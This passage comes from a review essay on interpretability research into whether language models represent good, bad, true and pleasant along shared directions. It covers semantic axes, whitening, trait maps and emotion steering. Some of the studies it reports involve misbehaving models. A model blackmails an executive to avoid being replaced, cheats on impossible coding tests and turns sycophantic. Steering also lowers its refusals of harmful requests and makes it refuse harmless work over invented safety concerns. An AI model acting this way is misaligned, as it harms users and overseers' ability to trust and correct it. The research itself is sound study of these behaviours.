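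The results support the claim that steering a word along one quality also moves it along others, but they don't show that a good-bad axis is responsible. Two scales can overlap because both involve approval, or because both involve activity or vibrancy, and in either case the side effects would be proportional to the cosine between the two scales. Isolating the good-bad axis would require ablating the first component and seeing which side effects disappear, which Kozlowski and colleagues didn't do.

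Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that cosines predicted side effects poorly. But they steered whole replies, while Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word and asked for a one-word judgement of it. A long reply gives the model many more ways to respond to steering, so cosines may predict the side effects less well.

### The same scales in the middle layers

The embedding matrix holds a word's vector before the model has processed it, but researchers more often steer the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the study there in 2026, using 32 scales and two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They could use all 360 words because they took vectors from prompts about each word rather than from single tokens. They chose layer 8 in the small model and layer 40 in the large one because preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure there, so other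 layers may have less of it.

The correlations with human ratings now ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The first three components of the words' scores accounted for more than 70% of the variance. When Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed the axes themselves, the first three accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. If the axes were unrelated, three components would account for 9.4%.

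The figure for the scores is higher because the words vary more in some directions than in others. In the toy model, two axes that share a modest good-bad component have a cosine of 0.20. If words vary equally in every direction, their scores on the two axes also correlate at 0.20. If the standard deviation along the good-bad axis is twice that in other directions, the correlation rises to 0.50, even though the axes are unchanged. The lower figures are therefore a better measure of how well the model separates the qualities.

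Those figures also limit how large a single good-bad axis could be. If the three components account for exactly 45%, the other 29 average 1.9% each. The second and third components can't be smaller than that, so the first accounts for at most 41%. The same calculation gives at most 28% for the large model. In the toy model, the first component accounted for 82% after a collapse. If all 32 axes were equally aligned with the good-bad axis, a first component of 41% would mean cosines of about 0.39 between pairs of axes, and one of 28% would mean cosines of about 0.26.

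As in the embeddings, the first component closely matches evaluation in the human survey, while the second and third match their human counterparts less well. But together the three components cover nearly the same three-dimensional space as the human ones, so, as with Peabody's traits, the difference may lie mainly in where the analysis places the axes.

### Why the larger model has smaller side effects

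Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the word vectors in these layers. They asked the models, for example, whether "piano" is more soft or hard, while pushing the hidden state along another axis, such as ugly to beautiful, by a third of its length. They changed it only at the positions of the word "piano", so the push couldn't directly force the answer. Side effects again followed the cosines in direction and size. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" made the models more likely to call it "soft".

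The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were smaller too, and the two models differed about tenfold in how strongly they responded to steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the weaker side effects more to the large model's weaker response to steering than to greater independence between the qualities it represents.

As in the toy model, the ratio of the two effects measures how entangled the qualities are. Suppose a push raises beauty by 30 points and kindness by 12 in one model, but raises beauty by 3 and kindness by 1.2 in another. The side effect on kindness is ten times larger in the first model, but the two qualities are equally entangled in both. Resistance may not be the whole explanation, since the first three components also hold less of the variance in the large model, which suggests that its axes overlap less.

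Percentage points can also hide side effects when a model is confident. In Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, many side effects seemed close to zero because the model had given one of the two answers almost no probability from the start. Doubling the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but only from 1% to 2%. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the changes in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, the side effects no longer clustered near zero.

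### The dispute over whitening

All of these results rely on ordinary cosines, which training doesn't determine, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. To score each possible next word, a model multiplies its final hidden state by that word's output vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. If we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of the hidden state, all the scores stay the same, so the model writes the same text. But the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.6.

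Park and colleagues propose a different way to measure angles. They argue that two concepts should be at right angles if each can change without the other, as with male-female and English-French. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. To find suitable angles, they use a transformation known as whitening, which rescales the space until words vary equally in every direction:

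x′ = Σ^(−1/2) x

Here x is a word's vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how word vectors vary across the whole vocabulary. Whitening shrinks the directions along which words vary most. In the earlier example, where words varied twice as much along the good-bad axis, it halves the good-bad component of each of the two axes and leaves the rest unchanged, so the cosine between them falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

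Park and colleagues tried this on 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical forms, word relations or translations. After whitening, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were largely related concepts, such as different verb forms. Steering also became more selective, in that adding the male-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't make the capitalized "King" more likely.

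Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces side effects, but they doubt that it preserves meaning. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20% (for example, from 0.50 to 0.40). They think people's judgements draw on the overlap between qualities, so a model without it represents those judgements less faithfully.

The disagreement partly comes from the choice of concepts. Whitening assumes that a random word's value on one concept is little help in predicting its value on the other. That is plausible for gender and French, but much less so for kindness and beauty. These two qualities can vary freely in Park and colleagues' sense, since a person can be kind and ugly, but across the words in the survey, ratings on value-laden scales tend to rise and fall together. Forcing such scales to be at right angles removes a real pattern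 in how people use words.

The 20% drop doesn't prove this, because whitening also magnifies the directions in which words hardly vary. Those directions may contain a lot of noise, which would lower the correlations whether or not the overlap was meaningful. A cleaner test would remove only the shared good-bad component and leave the other directions at their original size.

Finding kindness and beauty at right angles after whitening may also be poor evidence that a model represents them separately, because whitening may put nearly everything at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applied the same transformation to words for emotions. Joy came out nearly at right angles to sadness, although opposites ought to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated objects gave similar results, as did random vectors.

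More recent work also does not support the method as a general standard. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) considers the evidence from right angles weaker for this reason, and notes that its underlying theory applies only to a model's last layer. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the whitened directions help to map concepts from one language to another, and found no measurable improvement across 17 models and four language pairs.

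Park and colleagues are right that training doesn't guarantee that ordinary cosines mean anything. The best evidence that they do in these experiments is that they predict which qualities people associate with each other and which side effects follow from pushing a vector along one scale. Arbitrary numbers would be unlikely to predict either.

### How much the axes overlap

In the embeddings, many pairs of axes have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and many others are below 0.05. In the toy model, a cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 means a side effect is 10% to 30% as large as the intended effect, compared with about 80% in a collapse. The models therefore have a shared good-bad component, but most of each axis is separate from it.

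The true overlap could be larger, because noise in the axes lowers the cosines. When Grand and colleagues compared the line for one antonym pair with the average of the other lines for the same quality, the typical cosine was only 0.53. Averaging ten pairs reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and the errors in two axes will usually be almost at right angles. If each measured axis has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction it is meant to capture, a true cosine of 0.40 will appear as about 0.20. Correcting for that much noise would raise the range of 0.1–0.3 to about 0.2–0.6, which would be a considerable overlap but not a collapse onto a single axis.

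These experiments also tested single words, many of them names of things, such as "army" and "chair". Deciding whether winter is kind or cruel involves one word, while a request to "be kind" affects a whole reply. That reply also depends on the user's message and on how the company trained the model to follow instructions. Any of these differences could strengthen or weaken the overlap. People who write such requests mostly use words that also describe a person's character, and rarely use words like "army" or "chair".

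## Personality words: one good-bad axis or two

In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted nearly 18,000 English terms that describe a person. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves or someone they knew on a few hundred of these terms, and looked for the main factors behind the ratings. Many settled on the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (how anxious or moody someone is) and openness to ideas.

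### A large first factor

Cutler and Condon (2022) did the same with a language model in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*. They took 435 adjectives from an earlier survey and used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in missing words. For "kind", they gave it the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and kind personality" and averaged the model's vectors for the two blanks. Two adjectives get similar vectors if the model predicts similar words alongside them, so the method is more like guessing a person's other traits than looking up synonyms.

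Cutler and Condon compared the principal components of these vectors with those of the survey, in which 583 people rated themselves or a peer. They used the congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two components weight the words in the same proportions. It was 0.89 for the first component and 0.79 for both the second and third. By the usual convention, only the first is a fair match. The fourth and fifth had little in common with the survey's.

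The words with the highest loadings on the first component include "amiable" (0.83), "sincere" (0.81), "kind" (0.78) and "intelligent" (0.77). Cutler and Condon link this component to agreeableness. A plain good-bad factor would explain the list at least as well, since intelligence is not a form of agreeableness. The second component runs from "restrained" to "impetuous", and the third from "lax" and "gullible" to "strict" and "decisive".

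Averaged over eight versions of the sentence, the first component accounted for 20% of the variance, the second 12.6% and the third 9.3%. In the toy model, the first component accounted for 82% after a collapse. One of the 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried, a model trained to detect toxic comments, produced a single factor. So this kind of test can reveal a collapse, and the larger general-purpose models didn't show one.

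Correlations between adjectives were nearly three times as strong in DeBERTa as in the survey (0.25 against 0.09 on average, ignoring the sign). DeBERTa may exaggerate the halo effect, but this comparison can't establish that because the survey used single ratings, whose random error weakens correlations.

*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (Cutler and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the first factor. In all three sets of trait words, this factor ran from socially undesirable traits to desirable ones, and it correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in the survey data. This is the best evidence for a single axis among personality words. However, *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?* (Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021) points out that human ratings also produce a general factor, so finding one in a model doesn't show that the model makes fewer distinctions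 than people do.

### Two axes from 385 scales

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) got a different result by studying what a model does when it plays a character. They started from an online quiz where volunteers had rated about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each scale, one model wrote ten situations in which people at the two ends would act differently. A second, small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, then responded in character, for instance as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". A judge model discarded responses that didn't clearly show the trait. To get a direction for each scale, they subtracted the average hidden state at one end from the average at the other. This produced usable directions for 385 scales.

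The prompts included characters because the model often avoided the bad end of the scale when the prompt named only the trait. On 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, it gave too few usable responses at the harmful end.

The first component of the 385 directions explained 37% of the variance. It separates "knowledgeable" from "ignorant", "precise" from "vague" and "diligent" from "lazy", and Geng and colleagues read it as intellectual competence. The second explained 22% and separates "warm" from "cold", "kind" from "cruel" and "joyful" from "miserable". No other component reached 10%. These two components resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg found in people's judgements.

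Geng and colleagues compared the model with people by calculating two correlations for each pair of scales, one between people's average ratings of the characters and one between the model's directions. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.77, or 0.71 without the near-synonyms. Removing the first component from every direction lowered the agreement only to 0.61, so the agreement depends on much more than one axis.

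Some of the agreement may come from the characters, since the model was probably trained on text about many of the ones the volunteers rated. On the 220 scales that worked with every kind of prompt, the agreement was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without them. Geng and colleagues measured how the model arranges traits, but they didn't steer it along any of these directions, so they have no evidence that it uses this arrangement.

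Larger models give a similar result, but their first component doesn't always run from good to bad. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built directions for 240 traits in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The first component has "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end. The other end has "petty" and "bitter" in one model, but "whimsical" and "goofy" in another, which are not really vices. Lu and colleagues think this component measures how closely a reply resembles the model's default character, a helpful assistant. In two of the models, the third component has "empathetic" and "forgiving" at one end and "erudite" and "specialized" at the other, whereas a single good-bad axis would put all four words at the same end.

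### Bare words and acted traits

A model given the adjectives without surrounding sentences came closest to a plain good-bad split. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, sorted the vectors of 2,818 adjectives into six clusters. The words most typical of the tightest cluster were "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". Bouguettaya and Stuart conclude that, without social context, a negative dimension organises trait words.

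But all five of those words begin with "un-" or "in-", and Bouguettaya and Stuart suspect that basic features of the words drove the result. One tight cluster is also weak evidence of how much of the total variance a good-bad axis would account for. When they clustered only the adjectives that occur in a sample of Reddit comments, they again found a negative group ("upset", "angry", "unhappy"), but the paper gives conflicting figures for its size.

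The same clustering method gives a different result when a model acts out the traits. In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) told a version of Llama 3 8B to answer everyday requests with each of 179 personalities, then sorted the resulting directions into 20 clusters. Bad traits fell into several clusters, with "arrogant" and "hostile" in one and "disorganized" and "unreliable" in another.

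Asking for 20 clusters guarantees small groups, but it doesn't determine which words are grouped together. The clustering put "humble" and "modest" with "timid" and "submissive", and put "confident" and "determined" with "dishonest" and "manipulative". Each of these groups mixes favorable and unfavorable words, as Peabody's pair "thrifty" and "stingy" does.

### The choice of people and words

*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) asked models to describe the people who wrote 208 personal stories, and recorded the probability of each of 100 adjectives. The first five components explained 74.3% of the variance, and the paper matched them one to one with the Big Five. It called the first component extraversion because "energetic" and "daring" are at one end and "quiet" and "reserved" are at the other.

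The word with the highest loading on that component is "careless". But the component correctly sorted about 90% of the authors into extraverts and introverts, which supports the label better than the word list does.

But the stories' authors were fictional. GPT-4 wrote the stories for all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits, so a kind author was about as likely to be careless as careful. This design built in roughly five separate factors, which makes the study a poor guide to how traits go together in ordinary text.

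It is a better test for illusory halo. If a model inferred carefulness from kindness, a good-bad component should appear even among authors whose traits are unrelated. The first component isn't a good-bad one, since "careless" and "energetic" are at the same end. The second might partly be. Suh and colleagues call it openness, but it has "anxious", "distrustful" and "cold" at one end and "creative", "generous" and "energetic" at the other.

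The choice of words matters as much as the choice of people. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used emotions instead of traits, and its first component correlated with human ratings of valence, peaking at 0.72 to 0.83 in two open models. This is unsurprising, because emotions differ largely in how pleasant they are. Similarly, a list with many scales about intellect will tend to produce a large intellectual component. But the effect has limits. Cutler and Condon repeated their analysis with lists of 83, 1,710 and nearly 18,000 words, and the first three components appeared each time.

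Subtracting the average vector can hide a good-bad axis if every word on the list is good, but this doesn't explain the two axes that Geng and colleagues found. Each of their scales has a good and a bad end in no fixed order, so the directions nearly cancel out when averaged. The average is 6.8% as long as a typical direction, and subtracting it changed the agreement with people by less than 0.001.

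How researchers extract a direction can matter more. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B respond as 406 fictional characters with known Big Five scores, then tried two methods on the same hidden states. The directions that best predicted each of the five scores were nearly independent, but the directions of greatest variance were much the same for different traits.

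Frising and Balcells suggest that this shared direction carries no information about the traits, though it could be mistaken for a general factor. The independent directions also need some caution, because a method that searches for whatever predicts one trait can discount activity that several traits share, and so hide a real overlap.

### Turning one factor into two

An analyst can rotate principal components, as Peabody did with factors. This changes the axes but leaves the data points in place. Many personality researchers routinely use varimax, a rotation that spreads the variance more evenly across the components.

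Cutler and Condon's loadings show what a rotation can do. Take their first and third components, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

new axis A = (first − third) / √2

new axis B = (first + third) / √2

| Word | First component | Third component | Axis A | Axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amiable | 0.83 | −0.29 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| intelligent | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| naive | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.61 | −0.30 |
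| decisive | 0.13 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.57 |

Before the axes are rotated, "amiable" and "intelligent" both score high on one general factor. After rotation, "amiable" belongs mainly to axis A and "intelligent" to axis B, and the axes could naturally be called warmth and competence. Rotation doesn't change the words' positions relative to each other, so these two dimensions contribute 0.57 to the correlation between "amiable" and "intelligent" on either set of axes.

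Rotating the competence and warmth axes can also produce a substantial good-bad axis. In Geng and colleagues' map, a direction halfway between the two would run from "ignorant" and "cruel" to "knowledgeable" and "kind", and would account for (37 + 22)/2 = 29.5% of the variance. But the direction at right angles to it, from clever and cold to warm and ignorant, would account for the same share. In that model, the difference between two ways of being good is therefore as large as the difference between good and bad. No rotation could produce this if the model had collapsed the words onto a single axis, because too little variance would remain outside the first component.

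### What to expect from "be professional"

On the maps from acted traits, "professional" probably lies near "methodical" and "conscientious", so the instruction "be professional" should make a reply more careful and less playful, with little change in warmth. It might even make the reply colder, if "professional" also leans towards the erudite end of the component that runs from "erudite" to "empathetic". That would fit the loss of professionalism that Cho and colleagues measured when they asked for friendliness. If models had only a good-bad axis for character, "be professional" would instead make a reply warmer and wittier as well as more competent.

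The size of these effects is harder to predict. Frising and Balcells found that steering along their extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself but had limited influence on open-ended writing. Models may also have little room to improve on the main component. Lu and colleagues also analysed roles, such as consultant and bard, and found that the models' default replies were already very close to the consultant's end of the first component. A chatbot that is methodical by default can't become much more methodical on request, so "be professional" may most noticeably affect qualities the user didn't mention, such as humour and warmth.

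## Steering valence: effects on preferences, behaviour and judgements of truth

Researchers have steered models along valence, from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and recorded what changed. These experiments are more informative than a map of trait words, which can't show whether a model uses a good-bad direction when it writes or chooses. If valence is part of a single good-bad axis, steering a model towards pleasant emotions should make it rate things more highly and behave better, and steering it towards unpleasant emotions should do the reverse.

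### 171 emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

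The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlates with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Valence is therefore the largest dimension, but most of the variance lies outside it.

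In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found valence and arousal in two smaller open models, in English and Chinese. They used emotion labels to arrange the words, so their result is weaker evidence that the two dimensions emerge without such labels.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

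They then added an emotion vector to the hidden states at the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted Claude's preferences before steering.

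A single axis would predict this result, but the test couldn't easily have produced any other. A choice between two activities only shows which one the model prefers, so any vector that affects the choice must make an activity more or less attractive. The steering was also applied to the words for the activity, much as Kozlowski and colleagues steered the word "winter". It changed how the model evaluated an option, which is different from changing how the model behaves.

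### Happy and sad both reduce blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model during whole tasks, where it could respond in many more ways. In one, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex, who learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. They pushed the hidden state by 5% of its typical length:

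| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| None | 22% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

Calm is pleasant and desperation is unpleasant, so these five results fit a valence axis, but the results for other emotions don't. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, although they are near opposite ends of that axis. Weak steering towards anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage.

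The effect of steering evidently depends on the particular emotion, as well as on its valence and arousal. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and intense, but steering away from desperation eliminated blackmail, while steering away from nervousness increased it. With less nervousness, the model expressed fewer moral doubts about what it was doing.

Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were probably wrong. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with enough of the "loving" vector it called the paintings a profound gift. Steering away from the three emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. If the model used a single good-bad axis, steering towards "loving" should reduce both sycophancy and harshness, since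 both are faults. The trade-off instead resembles the one Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found when they trained models to be warm.

Some of these effects would be hard for a user to notice. On programming tasks with impossible tests, Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70% when steered strongly towards it. In one example of the steered model cheating, the text shows no sign of desperation, so a judge who scored only its tone would miss the side effect.

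### Arousal, refusals and the word "can't"

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered along valence and arousal instead of individual emotions. They built 27 emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from a large collection of labelled texts, and asked the model to rate how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. They then found the combinations of principal components that best matched the two sets of ratings, and made the two axes perpendicular.

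Valence was much easier to find than arousal. The first component correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89, whereas no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. When Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the axes, the correlations with human ratings peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the difference to the lack of context, since it is hard to judge how intense a situation is from a single word.

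Arousal had more consistent effects on behaviour than valence did. Raising it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and agree more with users' opinions, and lowering it did the opposite. At a moderate steering strength, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5% with more arousal and rose to 93.5% with less. Stronger steering had larger effects, but much of the output was no longer normal text.

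The effects of steering valence varied from test to test. Steering towards either end reduced agreement with the user in one test of sycophancy and made the text more intense in open-ended writing. If valence worked as a straight axis, steering towards opposite ends would have opposite effects. The effect on intensity does match human ratings, as people also tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant things as intense.

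These findings also conflict with those from Claude, where the calm vector increased sycophancy. Calm is a low-arousal emotion, so in Llama it should have reduced sycophancy unless its pleasantness outweighed the effect of low arousal. The tests also differed, since Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about opinions, while Claude wrote replies to people with implausible beliefs. An emotion's valence and arousal aren't enough to predict whether it will make a model more sycophantic.

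Sun and colleagues propose that steering works largely through individual words. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies, which more often began with words like "Here" or "Yes". If the two groups of words lie in different places on the valence-arousal plane, steering will directly make one group more likely. The model may then refuse because it has begun with "I can't", without any change in how it judges the request.

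To test this, they froze the model's scores for 21 typical words at their values for the start of the reply, so that the scores couldn't change during the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. Refusing therefore depends heavily on these words. The evidence that their emotional tone explains the effect of steering is weaker. On the paper's averages, the two groups of words differ by 0.023 in valence and only about 0.007 in arousal, so steering valence should have more effect than steering arousal, but the angle the paper reports between the groups implies the opposite.

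### One axis for good and true

In the experiments so far, valence affects choices and tone but doesn't reliably make behaviour better or worse. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make a much stronger claim for a single axis in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, arguing that models judge what is good and what is true along the same dominant direction, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis.

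They showed Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it to answer A for support or B for oppose. To find the axis, they used 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed, and took the first principal component of the hidden states at the end of the prompt. In a layer a little past the middle, this component explained 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 with those choices.

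Steering along the direction also affected tasks other than the one it came from. It made the model classify news headlines as more positive or more negative. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering pushed it towards the favourable word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Steering therefore didn't just favour whichever word came first.

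Lu, Song and Wang then looked for separate axes of valence and truth. For valence, they had the model classify 80 words as positive or negative. For truth, they had it judge whether statements about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b", were right or wrong. They used the first component from each task as that task's axis. The words' scores on the valence axis correlated at 0.964 with their scores on the axis from the value statements. The alphabet statements' scores on the truth axis and the value-statement axis correlated at 0.995, and the correlation for simple sums was 0.988.

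Steering also affected the model's reasoning. When Lu, Song and Wang steered it towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". In a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". In all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, steering against the facts produced more false arguments that fitted the imposed answer.

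The steered model resembles the students who disliked the cold lecturer and blamed his accent, but the model also got facts wrong.

### Why a correlation of 0.995 is compatible with two directions

As with the semantic axes, scores can correlate more strongly than the directions behind them. Lu, Song and Wang also compared the directions, and found that the axis from the value statements agreed with the truth axis at only 0.640 and with the valence axis at 0.556. (They used a correlation between the vectors' coordinates, which is usually close to the cosine.)

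The following calculation shows how both sets of numbers can be right. Let c be the cosine between two axes. Suppose that the items in a task vary s times as much along the task's own axis as along the part of the other axis that is at right angles to it, and that the two kinds of variation are unrelated. The correlation between the items' scores on the two axes is then

r = cs / √(c²s² + 1 − c²)

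| Cosine c between the axes | Correlation if s = 1 | If s = 5 | If s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

A large s is likely in these tasks. Each has two possible answers, so the hidden states tend to form two clusters, and the first component runs from one to the other. Any other direction that points partly the same way will put the items in nearly the same order. Even a cosine of 0.20 between the two directions could give a correlation of 0.93.

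The directions still overlap considerably, more than many of the semantic axes do (cosines of 0.1 to 0.3) but less than the 0.81 that a collapse produced in the toy model. Across the eight models, agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth. Models therefore seem to use some of the same mechanisms to judge goodness and truth, though much of each direction remains separate.

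### Saying yes

The shared part may encode something simpler than goodness, namely a willingness to approve of whatever the model is judging. Most of the tasks offer a choice between an approving answer and a disapproving one, such as support or oppose, positive or negative, and right or wrong. A direction that increased this willingness would pass all of these tests, even if the model represented good and true separately.

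This is consistent with the name "assent", and the results for other models also support it. Lu, Song and Wang tested whether scores in the alphabet task better predicted the model's own answers or the correct ones, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In seven of the eight models, the scores better predicted the model's own answers. Gemma 2 9B was right only 51% of the time, close to chance, yet the scores predicted its own answers perfectly and the correct ones at only 0.71. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the scores predicted the correct answers (0.999) better than the model's own (0.938).

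The choice between two words is the best evidence that the axis involves valence as well as approval, because the model wasn't approving or rejecting anything. But people also use "correct" and "incorrect" to agree and disagree. Lu, Song and Wang also steered along the axis from the value statements, not the one from the 80 words. Their results therefore don't show that making a word or reply more pleasant would change what a model accepts as true.

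Reversing the question to ask whether a true statement is false would separate truth from assent, because a model that knows the answer should say no. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used this check on a different direction in Qwen3-8B. That direction comes from simulated conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, the direction runs from the text before the assistant satisfies it to the text after.

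Jiang and colleagues found that, on competition maths problems, steering towards the high end of their direction made the model say more often that its answer would be correct. When they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, the same steering made it say yes less often, so the direction isn't merely a tendency to say yes. Because steering towards the low end made the model stop and reconsider more often, they interpret the direction as the model's confidence that its current approach will succeed.

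This kind of confidence differs from a general liking for things. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The word's projection on the direction rose when the model gave the word as an answer, but not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering an option in the list towards the high end of the direction also didn't make the model choose it more often.

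However, the preference did spread to an unrelated task. When Jiang and colleagues told these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering the model towards confidence had the same effect. Other words had little effect, and models trained to avoid a word showed the opposite pattern. This resembles a halo effect, because a favoured word changed how the model handled the surrounding code, though the change would be worse for a programmer who wants clear explanations.

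### A preference vector that depends on the character

A direction built from choices avoids some of the problems with yes-or-no questions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including coding problems, stories and harmful requests. They scored each task based on these choices and found the direction in the hidden states that best predicted the scores. They call this direction the preference vector. On new tasks, the vector's predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87.

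The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues had fitted it only to choices between tasks. True statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher, so a random true statement would outscore a random false one roughly 91% of the time. This result supports the idea that models connect truth with a broader kind of approval, and it was obtained without asking the model to support or oppose anything.

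But the ranking depends on which character the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones by almost the same margin. Replies that carried out harmful requests scored far lower than replies to similar harmless requests when the model played the default assistant, but slightly higher when it played a cruel character. A separate program that encodes only the content of a text still ranked the harmful replies lower, so the content alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. In a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

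The items on Gemma's axis can change position, unlike the words in the toy model, so the axis's upper end means something closer to "what this character would choose" than to "morally good" or "pleasant". A subjective instruction such as "be ruthless" also tells the model what sort of character to be, so it may change which qualities count as good as well as how good the reply is.

Gilg and colleagues could change the probability that Gemma chose the first of two tasks from about 1% to 99% by steering one task up along the preference vector and the other down. The vector's effects on whole replies look much less like a general change in goodness. Steering towards the preferred end increased compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and sometimes made the model turn down work as beneath it. Steering the other way made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns.

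Ablating this direction barely affected Gemma's preferences. The model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of cases, and ablating random directions changed more choices. Ablating a single direction can have a large effect, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found with film reviews, but Gemma could make the same choices without this one. Gilg and colleagues also found a second direction, at right angles to the first, that tracked the preferences of different characters almost as well (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58).

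The preference vector is therefore sufficient to change Gemma's choices but not necessary for them. In Qwen 3.5 122B, steering along the equivalent direction barely changed which task the model chose, even though the direction predicted preferences more accurately than in Gemma, at about 0.95. Qwen may respond less to steering because only some parts of its network process each token, so the result is weak evidence that larger models lack a shared direction.

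### Good news and bad news at different depths

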